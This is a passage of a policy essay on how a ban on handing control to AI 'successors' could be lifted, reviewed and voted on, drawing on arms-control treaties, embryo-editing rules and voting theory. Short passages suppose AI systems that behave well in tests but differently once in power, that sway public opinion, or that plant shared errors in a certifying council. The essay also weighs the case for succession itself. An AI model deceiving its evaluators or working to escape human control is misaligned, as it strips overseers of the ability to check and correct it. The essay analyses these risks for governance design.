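Ball's phrase is stricter than the Statement's. One of the Statement's signatories, thezvi, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. An opinion piece in Scientific American goes further and claims that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution. If that is right, even the scientific condition can never be met, and the Statement amounts to a permanent ban.

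### What treaties do instead

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes. Four concern nuclear weapons and missile defence, and the others cover warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Some have a term that the parties can extend, such as the fifteen years of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, and others run indefinitely. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave while the problem remains.

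Eight is a small sample, and the pattern may have a simple explanation. Nobody expects research to make anthrax weapons harmless, so the drafters had no end point to describe. A moratorium adopted as a postponement does have an end point, but its drafters would have almost no precedent for a clause describing it.

Finke assumes a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI systems, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Governments could relax such a treaty in steps by raising the cap. He judges possible conditions by four tests:

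- Accuracy: does the condition track the real level of risk, even when people try to game it?
- Verifiability: can everyone tell whether it holds?
- Sovereignty: does each state keep a plausible way out if its own assessment changes?
- Precedent: has something similar worked in an earlier agreement?

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from AI. His grades follow.

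| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
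| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Criteria to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. It is the only condition that gets a high grade for accuracy, but it has little precedent. A fixed date has more precedent but a lower grade for accuracy.

These are one researcher's judgements, and the grades for the incident condition look generous. Finke says that a period without incidents under the cap is only weak evidence, since it is far from clear that more powerful systems would be safe once the cap was gone. He also grades the condition high on verifiability, even though he says it may be hard to tell whether an AI system or its user caused a given harm. For succession, a clean record would be even weaker evidence, because how AI systems behave while people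 can switch them off shows little about what they would do when nobody could.

### Who certifies, and who writes the test

Finke suggests that a council of experts might certify that the conditions have been met. Governments could ask it one broad question, such as how likely catastrophe would be over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. As printed, his rule for using the answer is backwards, because it would end the agreement if the agreement was substantially *reducing* the risk. The mistake is harmless in a workshop paper, but correcting it in a treaty would require an amendment.

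Governments might not accept the council's answer anyway. They could weigh unemployment against extinction differently, or be more or less cautious than the experts, and they would know this before they signed. So Finke also considers narrower questions, like the prize problems that mathematicians set one another. One candidate is a test of how well an AI system resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. In a trial he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none of them broke it on all ten test cases. A certifier who stopped there would have passed the system, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days.

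The choice of certifier would be contentious too. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette Insights poll most often wanted international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. AI companies came fourth. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group the pollsters listed, though the sample of 2,000 can't have included many of them. A council needs people who understand the technology, but many of them work for companies that would gain from lifting the ban.

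Because good criteria are hard to write now, Finke would give a body created under the ban five years to propose them. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed to cut the chemicals causing it. The cuts followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss did, Finke would put restrictions first and set the criteria for lifting them later, when researchers had seen how the restrictions affected their work. Governments would have to approve the criteria, which guards against the body setting them too low or too high.

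Deferring the criteria is even more attractive for succession, since nobody today could write a competent test for whether a machine is conscious. But the body's staff would owe their jobs to the ban, and they might keep concluding that the criteria needed a few more years of work. The founding law would have to specify what happens if they never finish, because if the ban continued by default, its supporters would lose nothing by delaying.

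### Gaming the condition from both sides

Developers with a lot of money at stake will work on meeting the condition, whether or not that removes the danger the condition was meant to address. Finke expects this, and also expects some people to spend resources on keeping the restrictions after AI has become safe.

People who want the ban lifted can train systems to pass the published tests, fund the researchers whose agreement counts, or campaign for public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces, remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks) or people would get angry and not let the company build it. The AI systems that would succeed humans could also campaign. If hundreds of millions of people ask AI systems for advice every day, a poll on whether to trust AI systems with the future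 may partly measure how persuasive those systems are.

Those who want to keep the ban have an easier task, because they only have to stop the conditions from being met. Finke points out that they could cause AI incidents on purpose. One database he cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so if lifting the ban required a year without incidents, any saboteur could prevent it. A state could also refuse to join a global project whose completion would end the ban. And a scientist on the council who opposed succession on principle could keep asking for more studies.

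A drafter can make the conditions harder to manipulate by barring developers from seeing the tests in advance or paying the testers, and by setting a tolerable rate of incidents instead of requiring none. No similar safeguard is available for a condition based on public opinion, since campaigning is a normal part of politics.

People can also weaken a condition without cheating, as happened with the editing of human embryos. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it "irresponsible to proceed" with editing genes that children would inherit until two conditions were met. As the Hastings Center's *Should We Edit the Human Germline* records, researchers had to resolve the safety issues, and there had to be "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence has much the same structure.

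The bioethicist Françoise Baylis helped to organise that summit. Fourteen months later, in *Human Germline Genome Editing*, Baylis (2017) asked how the two American academies that co-hosted the summit could already have moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible". Another essay from the Hastings Center accuses the presidents of three national academies of abandoning the commitment to consensus. In 2018, the organisers of a second summit did judge that the conditions had not been met. But according to Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, an international commission then focused firmly on the scientific and technical side.

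None of these statements had the force of law, so nobody broke a rule. Committees of scientists worked on the half of the condition they knew how to work on. The same could easily happen under a succession ban. After thirty years there might be many safety tests and very little agreement about consciousness, and people would start to ask why the tests weren't enough.

### What changes when the subject is succession

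A drafter couldn't copy the Statement's first condition into a succession ban because of the word "controllably". An AI that stayed controllable would not be a successor, so the condition would make the ban permanent, perhaps without anyone intending it.

Without that word, researchers can test part of what remains: whether AI systems lie, sabotage work they dislike, and give back small amounts of authority on request. But a well-behaved successor could still be a disaster if it felt nothing, lived badly or wanted the wrong things.

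Consciousness is hard to test for in an AI system. Scientists study it in people largely by asking them what they experience, but a system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Theories of consciousness also disagree about whether a computer could feel anything at all. Even if researchers settled that, they would still need to know whether the successors' lives went well, and people have argued for millennia over whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or something else. A mind designed to love tedious work would live well on some of these views and terribly on others. To test whether the successors had good values, an examiner would need to know which values are good, which is what the long reflection was meant to find out.

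Bioethicists also disagree about whether people could ever reach consensus on such questions. In the Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, Carolyn Riley Chapman argues that people won't reach consensus on embryo editing. Some people believe that an embryo has the moral status of a person, and no safety trial bears on that belief. Baylis replies on the same page that this is too pessimistic, pointing to the rule that limits research on human embryos to their first 14 days and to the prohibition on reproductive cloning.

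Her definition of consensus is easier to meet than unanimity. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Editing the Human Genome* (2020), it requires dissenters to recognise that they have had an adequate hearing and to be able to stop opposing the decision without feeling morally compromised. People who disagree deeply about embryos could accept a 14-day limit on those terms. But both of her examples are agreements to restrict something. Lifting a succession ban by consensus would require people who regard succession as the end of everything they value to feel able to stand aside while it happened, and many of them never would.

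Baylis also says any such consensus is fragile, and a new event or belief can upset it. That is tolerable for a research rule, which people can renegotiate. But a single moment of agreement can end a succession ban for good, so a drafter who relies on consensus should require it to last, perhaps through several surveys over ten years or more.

### Three conditions compared

A law that ends the ban when an AI system passes the approved safety tests would be too loose. If a system gets through 3,000 independent trials without betraying anyone, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a betrayal rate above about one in a thousand. A system that made a million decisions a day could still betray people a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it would in power, which a deceptive system would avoid doing. The law would also set no condition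 about whether the system is conscious, and one system's pass would end the ban for all the others.

Suppose the ban ends only when scientists have proved that the successors are conscious and humanity agrees that they would make better use of the future. Nobody knows what such a proof would look like, and a small minority could withhold agreement for ever. In practice this is a permanent ban, and its supporters should have to defend it as one. Let *V* and *H* again be the values of a good succession and of a future that humans run for ever, and suppose that succession would happen without the ban, would be good with probability *p*, and would otherwise be worth nothing. The permanent ban is then the better choice only if *H* > *p* × *V*. Someone who thinks a human future is worth nine-tenths as much as a good succession should support the ban unless *p* is above 90 per cent. If they think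 it is worth only a tenth as much, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. People can reasonably hold either view, but voters who were promised a postponement were never given the choice.

A third version would require a reasoned decision. Legislators could vote on a particular transfer of control to particular systems after a commission had published its finding that the successors would probably be conscious, live well and act on defensible values. The commission would have to state how confident it was and which theories its answer depended on, reply to the strongest objections, and publish its dissenting members' report alongside its own. Baylis makes a similar demand for embryo editing, saying that someone will eventually have to present and defend the claim that consensus exists. Courts in many countries already review official decisions in roughly this way, checking whether the official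 considered the relevant evidence and gave adequate reasons, not whether the decision was right.

This condition can be met, and it doesn't require a philosophical proof. It is hard to verify, since two honest commissions could reach opposite findings from the same evidence. Its biggest weakness is that a skilled writer can produce respectable reasons for almost anything, and AI systems may be the most skilled writers available. The commission would therefore need members who could follow the argument without an AI system's help, and its finding should only permit a vote on lifting the ban, not lift it automatically.

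## Mandatory reviews

Under a mandatory review, someone must re-examine a succession ban at set times while the ban stays in force. The review's effect depends on what the reviewers have to do.

A duty to meet requires the members of a treaty to discuss how the ban is working, but they don't have to agree on anything. A duty to report requires a named body to examine the ban and publish its findings by a deadline, but nobody has to act on them. A duty to decide requires governments, legislators or voters to choose between stated options. If people neglect any of these duties, the existing rule usually stays in force. Under a moratorium that rule is the ban, so the mistake to worry about is letting a default that favours humans become permanent.

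### The duty to meet

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile germ weapons. Its text called for a review conference after five years, and members have held one about every five years since. Delegates have to consider new scientific developments that bear on the ban, as reviews of a ban on AI succession would probably need to. The Soviet Union took part in the conferences of 1980, 1986 and 1991 while running an enormous secret germ-weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992. The convention had no inspectors, so delegates could review little beyond what governments chose to tell them.

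At the 1986 meeting, members agreed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. But in 2001 they suspended the conference for a year after the United States proposed ending negotiations on a system of checks. Because the ban stayed in force throughout, members kept the protection they already had and were under little pressure to compromise.

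Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, also meet every five years. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, the 191 parties couldn't agree even on a weakened final document because the United States and Iran were fighting over Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already cut the passages on North Korea and the call for new arms talks between the United States and Russia. A final document needs unanimous approval, which members last reached in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

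Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 the delegates did adopt one part of their report, which described how they had organised the conference, according to the official text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

The draft superintelligence treaty provides for a conference every three years. A succession treaty could borrow that clause, and regular meetings would at least keep officials from rival states talking. But a war or a quarrel over a data centre could take up a whole conference, and delegates might go decades without discussing whether the ban was still a good idea.

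### The duty to report

Australia's review of its cloning laws shows how much a report can achieve. In December 2002 its parliament passed two laws that banned human cloning and allowed research on surplus embryos from fertility treatment only under licence. Both laws required an independent review within three years. The government appointed a six-person committee chaired by the former federal judge John Lockhart. *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning* (Beran, 2005) reported that the committee took six months, read more than 1,000 submissions and heard from more than 100 people.

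The Legislation Review Committee (2005) delivered a unanimous report with 54 recommendations on 19 December 2005, the day it was due. It recommended keeping the bans on cloning to produce a baby and on creating embryos from egg and sperm for research. But it also recommended letting licensed scientists create cloned embryos for medical research, as long as nobody implanted them or let them develop beyond 14 days.

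The government did not introduce a bill to carry this out. Kay Patterson, a senator from the governing party, introduced one herself, and members could vote as they wished. Parliament passed it, relaxing one part of the ban. They Vote For You, a website that tracks the Australian parliament, records that the bill passed its second reading in the lower house in 2006 by a small majority. In another free vote, senators narrowly agreed to raise the penalties for breaking the rest of the ban to 15 years in prison. If no senator had taken up the report, the 2002 ban would have continued unchanged.

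France has written reviews into its bioethics laws since 1994 and has finished every revision late. The 1994 laws were due for re-examination within five years, but parliament didn't pass the revision until 2004. The 2004 law also set a five-year deadline, and the next revision came in 2011. The 2011 law allowed seven years, and parliament took ten. The old rules applied in the meantime, so single women and female couples, for example, had no right to fertility treatment in France until 2021. Parliament made one of the biggest changes without waiting for a scheduled review, when in 2013 it replaced its ban on embryo research, which already had exceptions, with a system of permits.

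The European Union's AI Act has a much shorter cycle. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the list of prohibited AI practices, and to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission has to propose amendments only "if necessary". The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the first assessment, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, came out in May 2026.

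The Commission consulted governments, collected 547 responses from companies, charities and others, and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents. Most of the governments that took part in the discussion saw no need to change the prohibitions yet. This was reasonable, since enforcement wouldn't start until August 2026 and there was little experience to review.

The Commission's report identified one potential gap, AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. But Gökmen (2026), in *EU nations agree to ban AI applications used to create non-consensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported on 7 May that negotiators had agreed to prohibit such systems. The Commission adopted its report thirteen days later. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Evidence gathered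 for the review may have helped the negotiators, but the law changed through a separate bill that mostly postponed other obligations.

All three systems continued while the law changed, and in two of them important changes came from outside the reviews. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a legislature should be free to act between reviews. But it means a drafter can't rely on a report to start a debate that no politician wants.

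### The duty to decide

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also originally imposed a duty to decide on its members. Article X(2) required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, which meant 1995. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains that members had to choose, by majority, between continuing the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. Article X(2) didn't include an option to end the treaty immediately, or specify what would happen if the conference made no choice.

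By the third week, Canada had collected signatures for indefinite extension from more than half the members, but the delegates still couldn't agree on how to hold a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, conference president Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka avoided the dispute by asking them to agree by consensus that a majority existed. The draft decision states that because that majority exists, the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" (United Nations, 1995). On 11 May the conference adopted the decision without a vote, with 174 of the 179 members taking part.

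The same conference made its required decision on extending the treaty but failed to agree on a declaration reviewing how the treaty had worked. The comparison is unusually fair for diplomacy, because the same people attempted both tasks in the same weeks. The decision had a short list of options and needed only a majority, while the declaration needed agreement on everything in it. The comparison isn't perfect, since some governments badly wanted the extension and campaigned for it much harder than governments do for a declaration.

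States without nuclear weapons could bargain before they agreed to the extension, and they got a "politically binding package" that included stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles. Afterwards they had no extension left to withhold, and recent reviews have failed three times in a row. The treaty survived these failures and North Korea's exit, but the duty to decide worked only once because the members used it to make the treaty permanent.

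At each review of a succession ban, the responsible body could be allowed to keep the ban until the next review, narrow it, or open the procedure for lifting it, but not to make it permanent. If the body failed to choose, the ban would continue.

Fourteen American states must periodically let voters decide whether to call a convention to rewrite the state constitution. Michigan holds this vote every sixteen years. WCMU's *Michigan voters to decide if it's time for a constitutional convention* (2026) quotes an explanation for the interval. People need a few years to notice a serious problem with the structure of government, according to this explanation, and should be able to judge it by the sixteenth year.

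Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention in November 2026, as they had in 1978, 1994 and 2010. With 16 per cent of the votes counted, 75.6 per cent were against, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). If the measure had passed, 148 elected delegates would have drafted a revision, which voters could still have rejected. Voters in New York in 2017, Alaska in 2022 and Rhode Island in 2024 also rejected conventions. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History* (2026) counts eleven states that revised their constitutions between 1948 and 1975, and only two since.

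Voters may reject a convention because they like their constitution, or because a convention could change anything in it, including the parts they like. WCMU mentions caution as one possible reason. Voters would probably be at least as cautious about a question on AI succession, since it would frighten them much more than one about the structure of Michigan's government.

 

Repeatedly voting to keep the ban would still differ from neglecting to review it. If voters kept it every sixteen years, close to the nineteen that Jefferson allowed, each generation would have agreed to it. Hanson's worry that people simply get used to such a ban would remain, but its supporters could no longer avoid a review by promising one later.

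### What gives a review force

Lockhart's committee had some independence from the government that appointed it, because every state had to agree to the members. Without that kind of protection, opponents can dismiss a review whatever it finds. When a British parliamentary committee supported research on cloned embryos, critics called its report "a whitewash" written by supporters of cloning, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Committee decides therapeutic cloning can go ahead*. For a ban on AI succession, neither the ban's inspectors nor AI developers should choose the reviewers alone.

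A review's agenda determines which mistakes the reviewers can find. Australian law required the committee to consider new technology, medical research, community standards and the case for a stem cell bank, and to recommend amendments. The European Commission had no such list for the AI Act's prohibitions and worked out its own test. The Commission asks whether a harmful new practice falls outside the current prohibitions and whether other EU laws leave a gap. Both questions are about adding prohibitions, although the Act does have a test for removing uses from its separate high-risk list. If a succession ban had only a test for additions, it could grow at every review, but reviewers would never have to consider lifting it.

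A required vote guards against a report being ignored, and a published response shows what happened to each recommendation. An Australian Senate committee drew up a table that matched Lockhart's recommendations to the relevant parts of the 2006 bill. Such a table would take little work to produce, and a moratorium could require the government to publish one within six months, with a reason for every recommendation it rejected.

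Mandatory reviews don't guarantee change. The 2006 amendments required another independent review, which Peter Heerey chaired. In its 2011 *Report of the independent review of the Prohibition of Human Cloning*, the Legislation Review Committee said the basic structure of the law should stay, and most of its 33 recommendations clarified the law or kept existing requirements. That may have been the right answer, but the contrast with Lockhart's report suggests that his had so much effect partly because patients and scientists wanted something specific from it.

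### Whether reviewers would question the ban itself

The whaling moratorium adopted in 1982 required a scientific review by 1990, and the moratorium is still in force. Better counts of whales can't settle whether killing them is wrong. Reviews of a succession ban would have the same difficulty, because inspectors can count violations but can't determine by inspection whether humans ought to stay in charge.

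Treaty reviewers usually take the treaty's purpose for granted. The 1995 decision that strengthened reviews of the nuclear treaty, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, defines their aim as assuring that members are fulfilling the treaty's purposes and provisions. That aim makes sense for nuclear weapons, but in a succession ban the same wording would have reviewers check that humans still controlled the future without considering whether humans should keep that control.

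Lockhart's Legislation Review Committee examined moral questions because the law required it to consider community standards. It held that the greater an activity's potential benefits, the stronger and more widely shared the objections must be to justify a ban. It added that the case for making something a crime weakens as the range of ethical views widens. Advocates of succession claim astronomical benefits, and people disagree about it profoundly, so on these principles a review could recommend lifting the ban simply because the argument was unresolved. The committee also accepted that a total ban may be justified where the benefits are not yet established, or where objections are widespread and deeply held. Reviewers could therefore cite its report to support either keeping the ban or lifting it.

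A bigger difference between the two cases is that Australia's parliament could have banned embryo research again if it had regretted licensing it. Disagreement is a good reason to let people make their own choices when those choices are separate and reversible, but succession would make one choice for everyone.

The committee also argued that because the law already let fertility clinics create and destroy surplus embryos, it would be inconsistent to forbid scientists to create and destroy cloned ones. Applied to AI, this kind of argument would make each transfer of power a reason for the next. If AI systems already decide welfare appeals, a reviewer could ask why they shouldn't decide criminal ones, and then why they shouldn't appoint the judges. A review should examine how much control people have given up in total and whether they could still take it back.

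### A review that hears both sides

A better review would separate enforcement from the moral question of whether some form of succession had become better than continued human control. One office could report every year on violations and new evidence, and a separate commission would consider the moral question every ten years.

The commission would fund two teams, one to argue for lifting or narrowing the ban and one to argue for keeping it. Both would get the same money, time and access to evidence. Team members should believe what they argue, since someone assigned to play devil's advocate can easily do it half-heartedly. The first team might develop Shiller's argument that artificial beings could live much better lives, and his point that keeping humans in charge is itself a choice. The second might argue that nobody has shown that such beings would feel anything or would give power back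 if asked. Each team would have to answer the other in writing and state what evidence would change its mind.

Before reaching a conclusion, the commission would have to summarise each case in terms that its advocates accepted as fair. It would also have to hear compromises that a contest between two teams might exclude, such as leaving humans the solar system. Legislators would then have a year to publish their answer and hold a recorded vote. If they missed the deadline, the ban would continue, but the vote would go to the top of their agenda at every sitting until they held it.

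If no one were paid to make the case for replacing humanity, the commission would hear mostly from developers and officials with a stake in the outcome. Some people will still object to spending public money on making that case.

The quality of such reviews matters more than their number. If the ban has become a mistake, and each ten-yearly review has a one in five chance of discovering this and getting the ban lifted, the chance that it lasts another century is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). If reviewers look only at enforcement and their chance of getting it lifted falls to one in fifty, the chance that it lasts the century rises to 82 per cent. Frequent votes increase the opposite risk, that a good ban is wrongly lifted. If each vote has a one per cent chance of doing this, the risk over a century is about 10 per cent with ten votes and 63 per cent with annual votes. These figures are illustrative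 and treat the reviews as independent, but they are a reason to hold votes less often than reports are published.

Even an honest commission could keep a mistaken ban forever. By Bostrom's reckoning, ten more years of delay would do almost no harm compared with a small risk of ruin, so at every review the cautious choice would be to wait for the next one. Each decision to wait could be reasonable, and the ban could still become permanent. The commission should have to name what it expects people to learn in the next ten years that could change its conclusion, and the next commission should have to report whether they learned it. If the commission can't name anything, it has no case for waiting, and it should tell legislators whether it would keep the ban permanently.

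## Majorities, supermajorities and vetoes

The law must specify how many votes legislators need to hand control to particular AI systems once the commission has published its findings. Requiring a high degree of confidence is different from requiring a large share of the votes. People who want to be very sure before lifting a ban often ask for a very high threshold, as though 90 per cent confidence meant 90 per cent of the votes. A drafter who confuses the two could end up with a permanent ban or, if the ban expires by default, a hasty succession.

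### How sure to be before lifting

Let *G* be what a good succession would gain compared with keeping the ban, and *L* what a bad one would lose. If *p* is the probability that the succession would be good, lifting the ban makes sense when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If a bad succession would lose nine times as much as a good one would gain, *L* = 9*G* and *p* must exceed 0.9. If the loss and gain are equal, *p* need only exceed 0.5. The earlier comparison between *H* and *p* × *V* is the special case where a bad succession is worth nothing. Then *L* = *H* and *G* = *V* − *H*, so *p* must exceed *H*/*V*.

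This formula compares lifting the ban now with keeping it forever, but legislators can also wait. Suppose they put *p* at 0.95, with *L* = 9*G*. Lifting the ban now has an expected value of 0.95*G* − 0.45*G*, or 0.5*G*. Suppose also that ten more years of research would settle the question, and that the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. If they wait, they lift the ban only if the answer is yes, and the expected value is 0.95 × 0.9*G*, or about 0.86*G*. Waiting is better unless *p* exceeds about 0.989.

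More generally, if waiting would settle the question but lose a fraction *d* of the gain, the required confidence rises to *L* / (*L* + *dG*). By Bostrom's estimate, a ten-year delay would lose about a hundred-millionth of the gain, which makes the required confidence so close to certainty that nobody could reach it. Research rarely settles a question so neatly, though, and if ten more years would teach people nothing, the required confidence falls back to 0.9. It therefore depends on what people still expect to learn.

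None of this determines the voting threshold. The law could instruct each legislator to vote for lifting the moratorium only if they were at least 90 per cent sure. A bare majority would then already reflect a lot of caution, and requiring a nine-tenths majority would apply the same caution twice. How informative a vote is also depends on how reliable the voters are and whether they all rely on the same evidence.

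### One vote by a council of nine

A hypothetical council of nine votes once on whether to lift the ban, and lifting it takes at least six votes. Each member has a 0.7 chance of judging correctly whether the proposed succession would be good, and their errors are independent. If the succession would be bad, each member votes to lift the ban with probability 0.3, and the council wrongly lifts it 2.5 per cent of the time. If the succession would be good, each member votes to lift the ban with probability 0.7, and the council wrongly keeps it 27.0 per cent of the time.

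| Votes needed to lift | Wrongly lifts, if succession would be bad | Wrongly keeps, if succession would be good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 27.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 53.7% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.04% | 80.4% |
| 9 of 9 | about 0.002% | 96.0% |

Raising the requirement from five votes to six stops about seven more bad successions in every hundred. Raising it from eight to nine stops about four more in every ten thousand, and blocks another sixteen good ones in every hundred.

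For this council, the 0.9 bar corresponds to a number of votes. Each vote to lift multiplies the odds that the succession is good by 7/3, and each vote to keep divides them by 7/3. If the odds were even beforehand, a 5–4 vote brings *p* to 0.70 and a 6–3 vote brings it to 0.93, so six votes are enough. If people initially thought the succession had a one in ten chance of being good, a 6–3 vote brings *p* to 0.59 and a 7–2 vote to 0.88, so the council would need eight votes. Only the margin matters, so a 51–48 vote in a council of 99 equally reliable members is as informative as a 6–3 vote in a council of nine. Requiring 90 per cent confidence can therefore justify a threshold of 67 per cent, 89 per cent or just under 52 per cent, depending on the starting odds and the size of the council.

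Now suppose the ban expires unless six of the nine members vote to renew it. If succession would be bad, each member votes to renew with probability 0.7, and the ban wrongly lapses whenever five or fewer do. That happens 27.0 per cent of the time. With the same members, evidence and two-thirds rule, the risk of hasty succession was less than a tenth as large, at 2.5 per cent, when the ban continued by default. Anyone proposing a supermajority as a safeguard therefore has to specify whether it is needed to lift the ban or to renew it.

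With a threshold of five, the default would make no difference as long as all nine members voted, because one side would always have at least five votes. With a higher threshold, some splits would leave neither side with enough votes, and the default would determine the outcome.

Vermeule (2005) argues in *Absolute Voting Rules* that voting rules differ not only in the size of the majority they require but also in whether they count it as a share of all members or of those who vote. If a rule requires five votes from a council of nine and two members are absent, a 4–3 vote to lift the ban fails, and so does a 4–3 vote to renew it. Opponents of an expiring ban could then end it by staying away, so the threshold for renewal should be a share of the votes cast.

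### When members make the same mistake

The mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind such calculations in 1785. When a group of fairly reliable voters decides by simple majority, it is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, the council of nine is right 90.1 per cent of the time, and a council of 99 would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

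Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, list the assumptions of the basic version. The voters are independent and equally competent, and they choose between two options, one of which is better. Each option is equally likely beforehand to be the better one. The voters must also be right more often than not. If each of the nine were right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 27 per cent of the time, and adding members would lower that figure further. Nobody knows whether experts do better than chance on a question such as whether an AI system is conscious, because there are no settled cases to check their answers against.

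The independence assumption is the most worrying. Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, calls it highly problematic even for voters who never communicate, because one answer is often easier to recognise as correct than the other. A crude, hostile AI system might be easy to identify, while a patient one might fool everybody. If all nine members rely on the same misleading safety report, they effectively cast a single vote, and the chance of wrongly lifting the ban is 30 per cent whether the law requires five votes or nine. A high threshold protects against individual errors but not against shared ones, which a deceptive AI system would try to cause. Giving council members separate investigators might help more than raising the threshold from six to eight.

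The table also assumes that members vote as they judge, and they may have reason not to. In *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) find that when people want the same outcome but differ in ability, it is rational for them to vote on their own information under a supermajority rule only if that rule is the best one available. If lifting the ban requires unanimity, a doubtful member's vote matters only when the other eight have all voted to lift it. If those eight voted on their own judgement, the odds that they are right and the doubter is wrong are about 377 to one, so the doubter should vote to lift it too. But if every member reasons like this, a council full of doubters could lift the ban.

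*Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) reports that research on this kind of voting concluded that unanimity always leads to some mistakes, while majority rule uses information efficiently once there are enough voters. The paper also points out that the voting rule affects which proposal people vote on. A developer who needs seven votes instead of five might offer a smaller transfer of power with more safeguards. The table assumes a fixed proposal, so it leaves out this benefit of a high threshold.

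A unanimity rule gives every member a veto but no milder way to object. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, argue for majority rule with veto power, under which members can vote against a proposal without blocking it, or block it with a separate veto. This would help a council whose members used the veto only when they had strong evidence. But anyone who opposed succession on principle would veto every proposal to lift the ban, so appointing one such person would make it permanent.

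### What majority rule treats equally

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that satisfies a short list of conditions, including counting all voters equally (anonymity) and treating both options equally (neutrality). In *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a New Republic review of a book against supermajorities, Adrian Vermeule notes that a supermajority rule breaks neutrality because it favours the status quo. *More on Supermajority Rules*, a reply in Law & Liberty, points out that such a rule still satisfies anonymity.

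Whether a voting rule should treat "lift" and "keep" alike depends on the options. Neutrality makes little sense if the loss from a mistaken succession, *L*, would be nine times the gain from a good one, *G*. People disagree about the sizes of *L* and *G*, so advocates of succession could fairly object that a two-thirds rule writes one side's estimate into law before the debate has begun. But a bare majority rule also writes in an estimate, namely that the two mistakes are equally bad.

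The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined citizens choosing a constitution without knowing which side of later disputes they would be on. A higher voting threshold makes it less likely that others will impose a harmful decision on them, but it also makes agreement slower and harder to reach. The citizens should choose the threshold that minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement. Everyone could lose everything in a bad succession, so this argument favours a high threshold for lifting the ban.

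The argument that supermajority rules protect minorities assumes that the harm comes from changing the law. Vermeule cites Anthony McGann's objection that these rules also make it harder for a minority to escape a harm it already suffers. If conscious AI systems lived under a moratorium without legal protection, requiring a two-thirds vote for every amendment would make that protection harder to win. A drafter could avoid much of this problem by applying the high threshold only to transfers of control, so that an ordinary majority could still ban cruelty to AI systems.

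Higher thresholds can also prevent voting in circles. Suppose legislators must choose between the ban, full succession, and the compromise that leaves humans the solar system. They divide into three equal groups:

- One group prefers the ban to the compromise, and the compromise to full succession.
- Another prefers the compromise to full succession, and full succession to the ban.
- The remaining group prefers full succession to the ban, and thinks the compromise combines the drawbacks of both.

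Suppose two-thirds of a legislature prefer the ban to a compromise, two-thirds prefer the compromise to full succession, and two-thirds prefer full succession to the ban. With ordinary laws, the legislature could keep replacing one option with another for years. Here it would stop once it chose full succession, because it couldn't undo that choice. If the ban is in force and someone proposes full succession, the proposal passes, and the two-thirds who prefer the compromise never get it.

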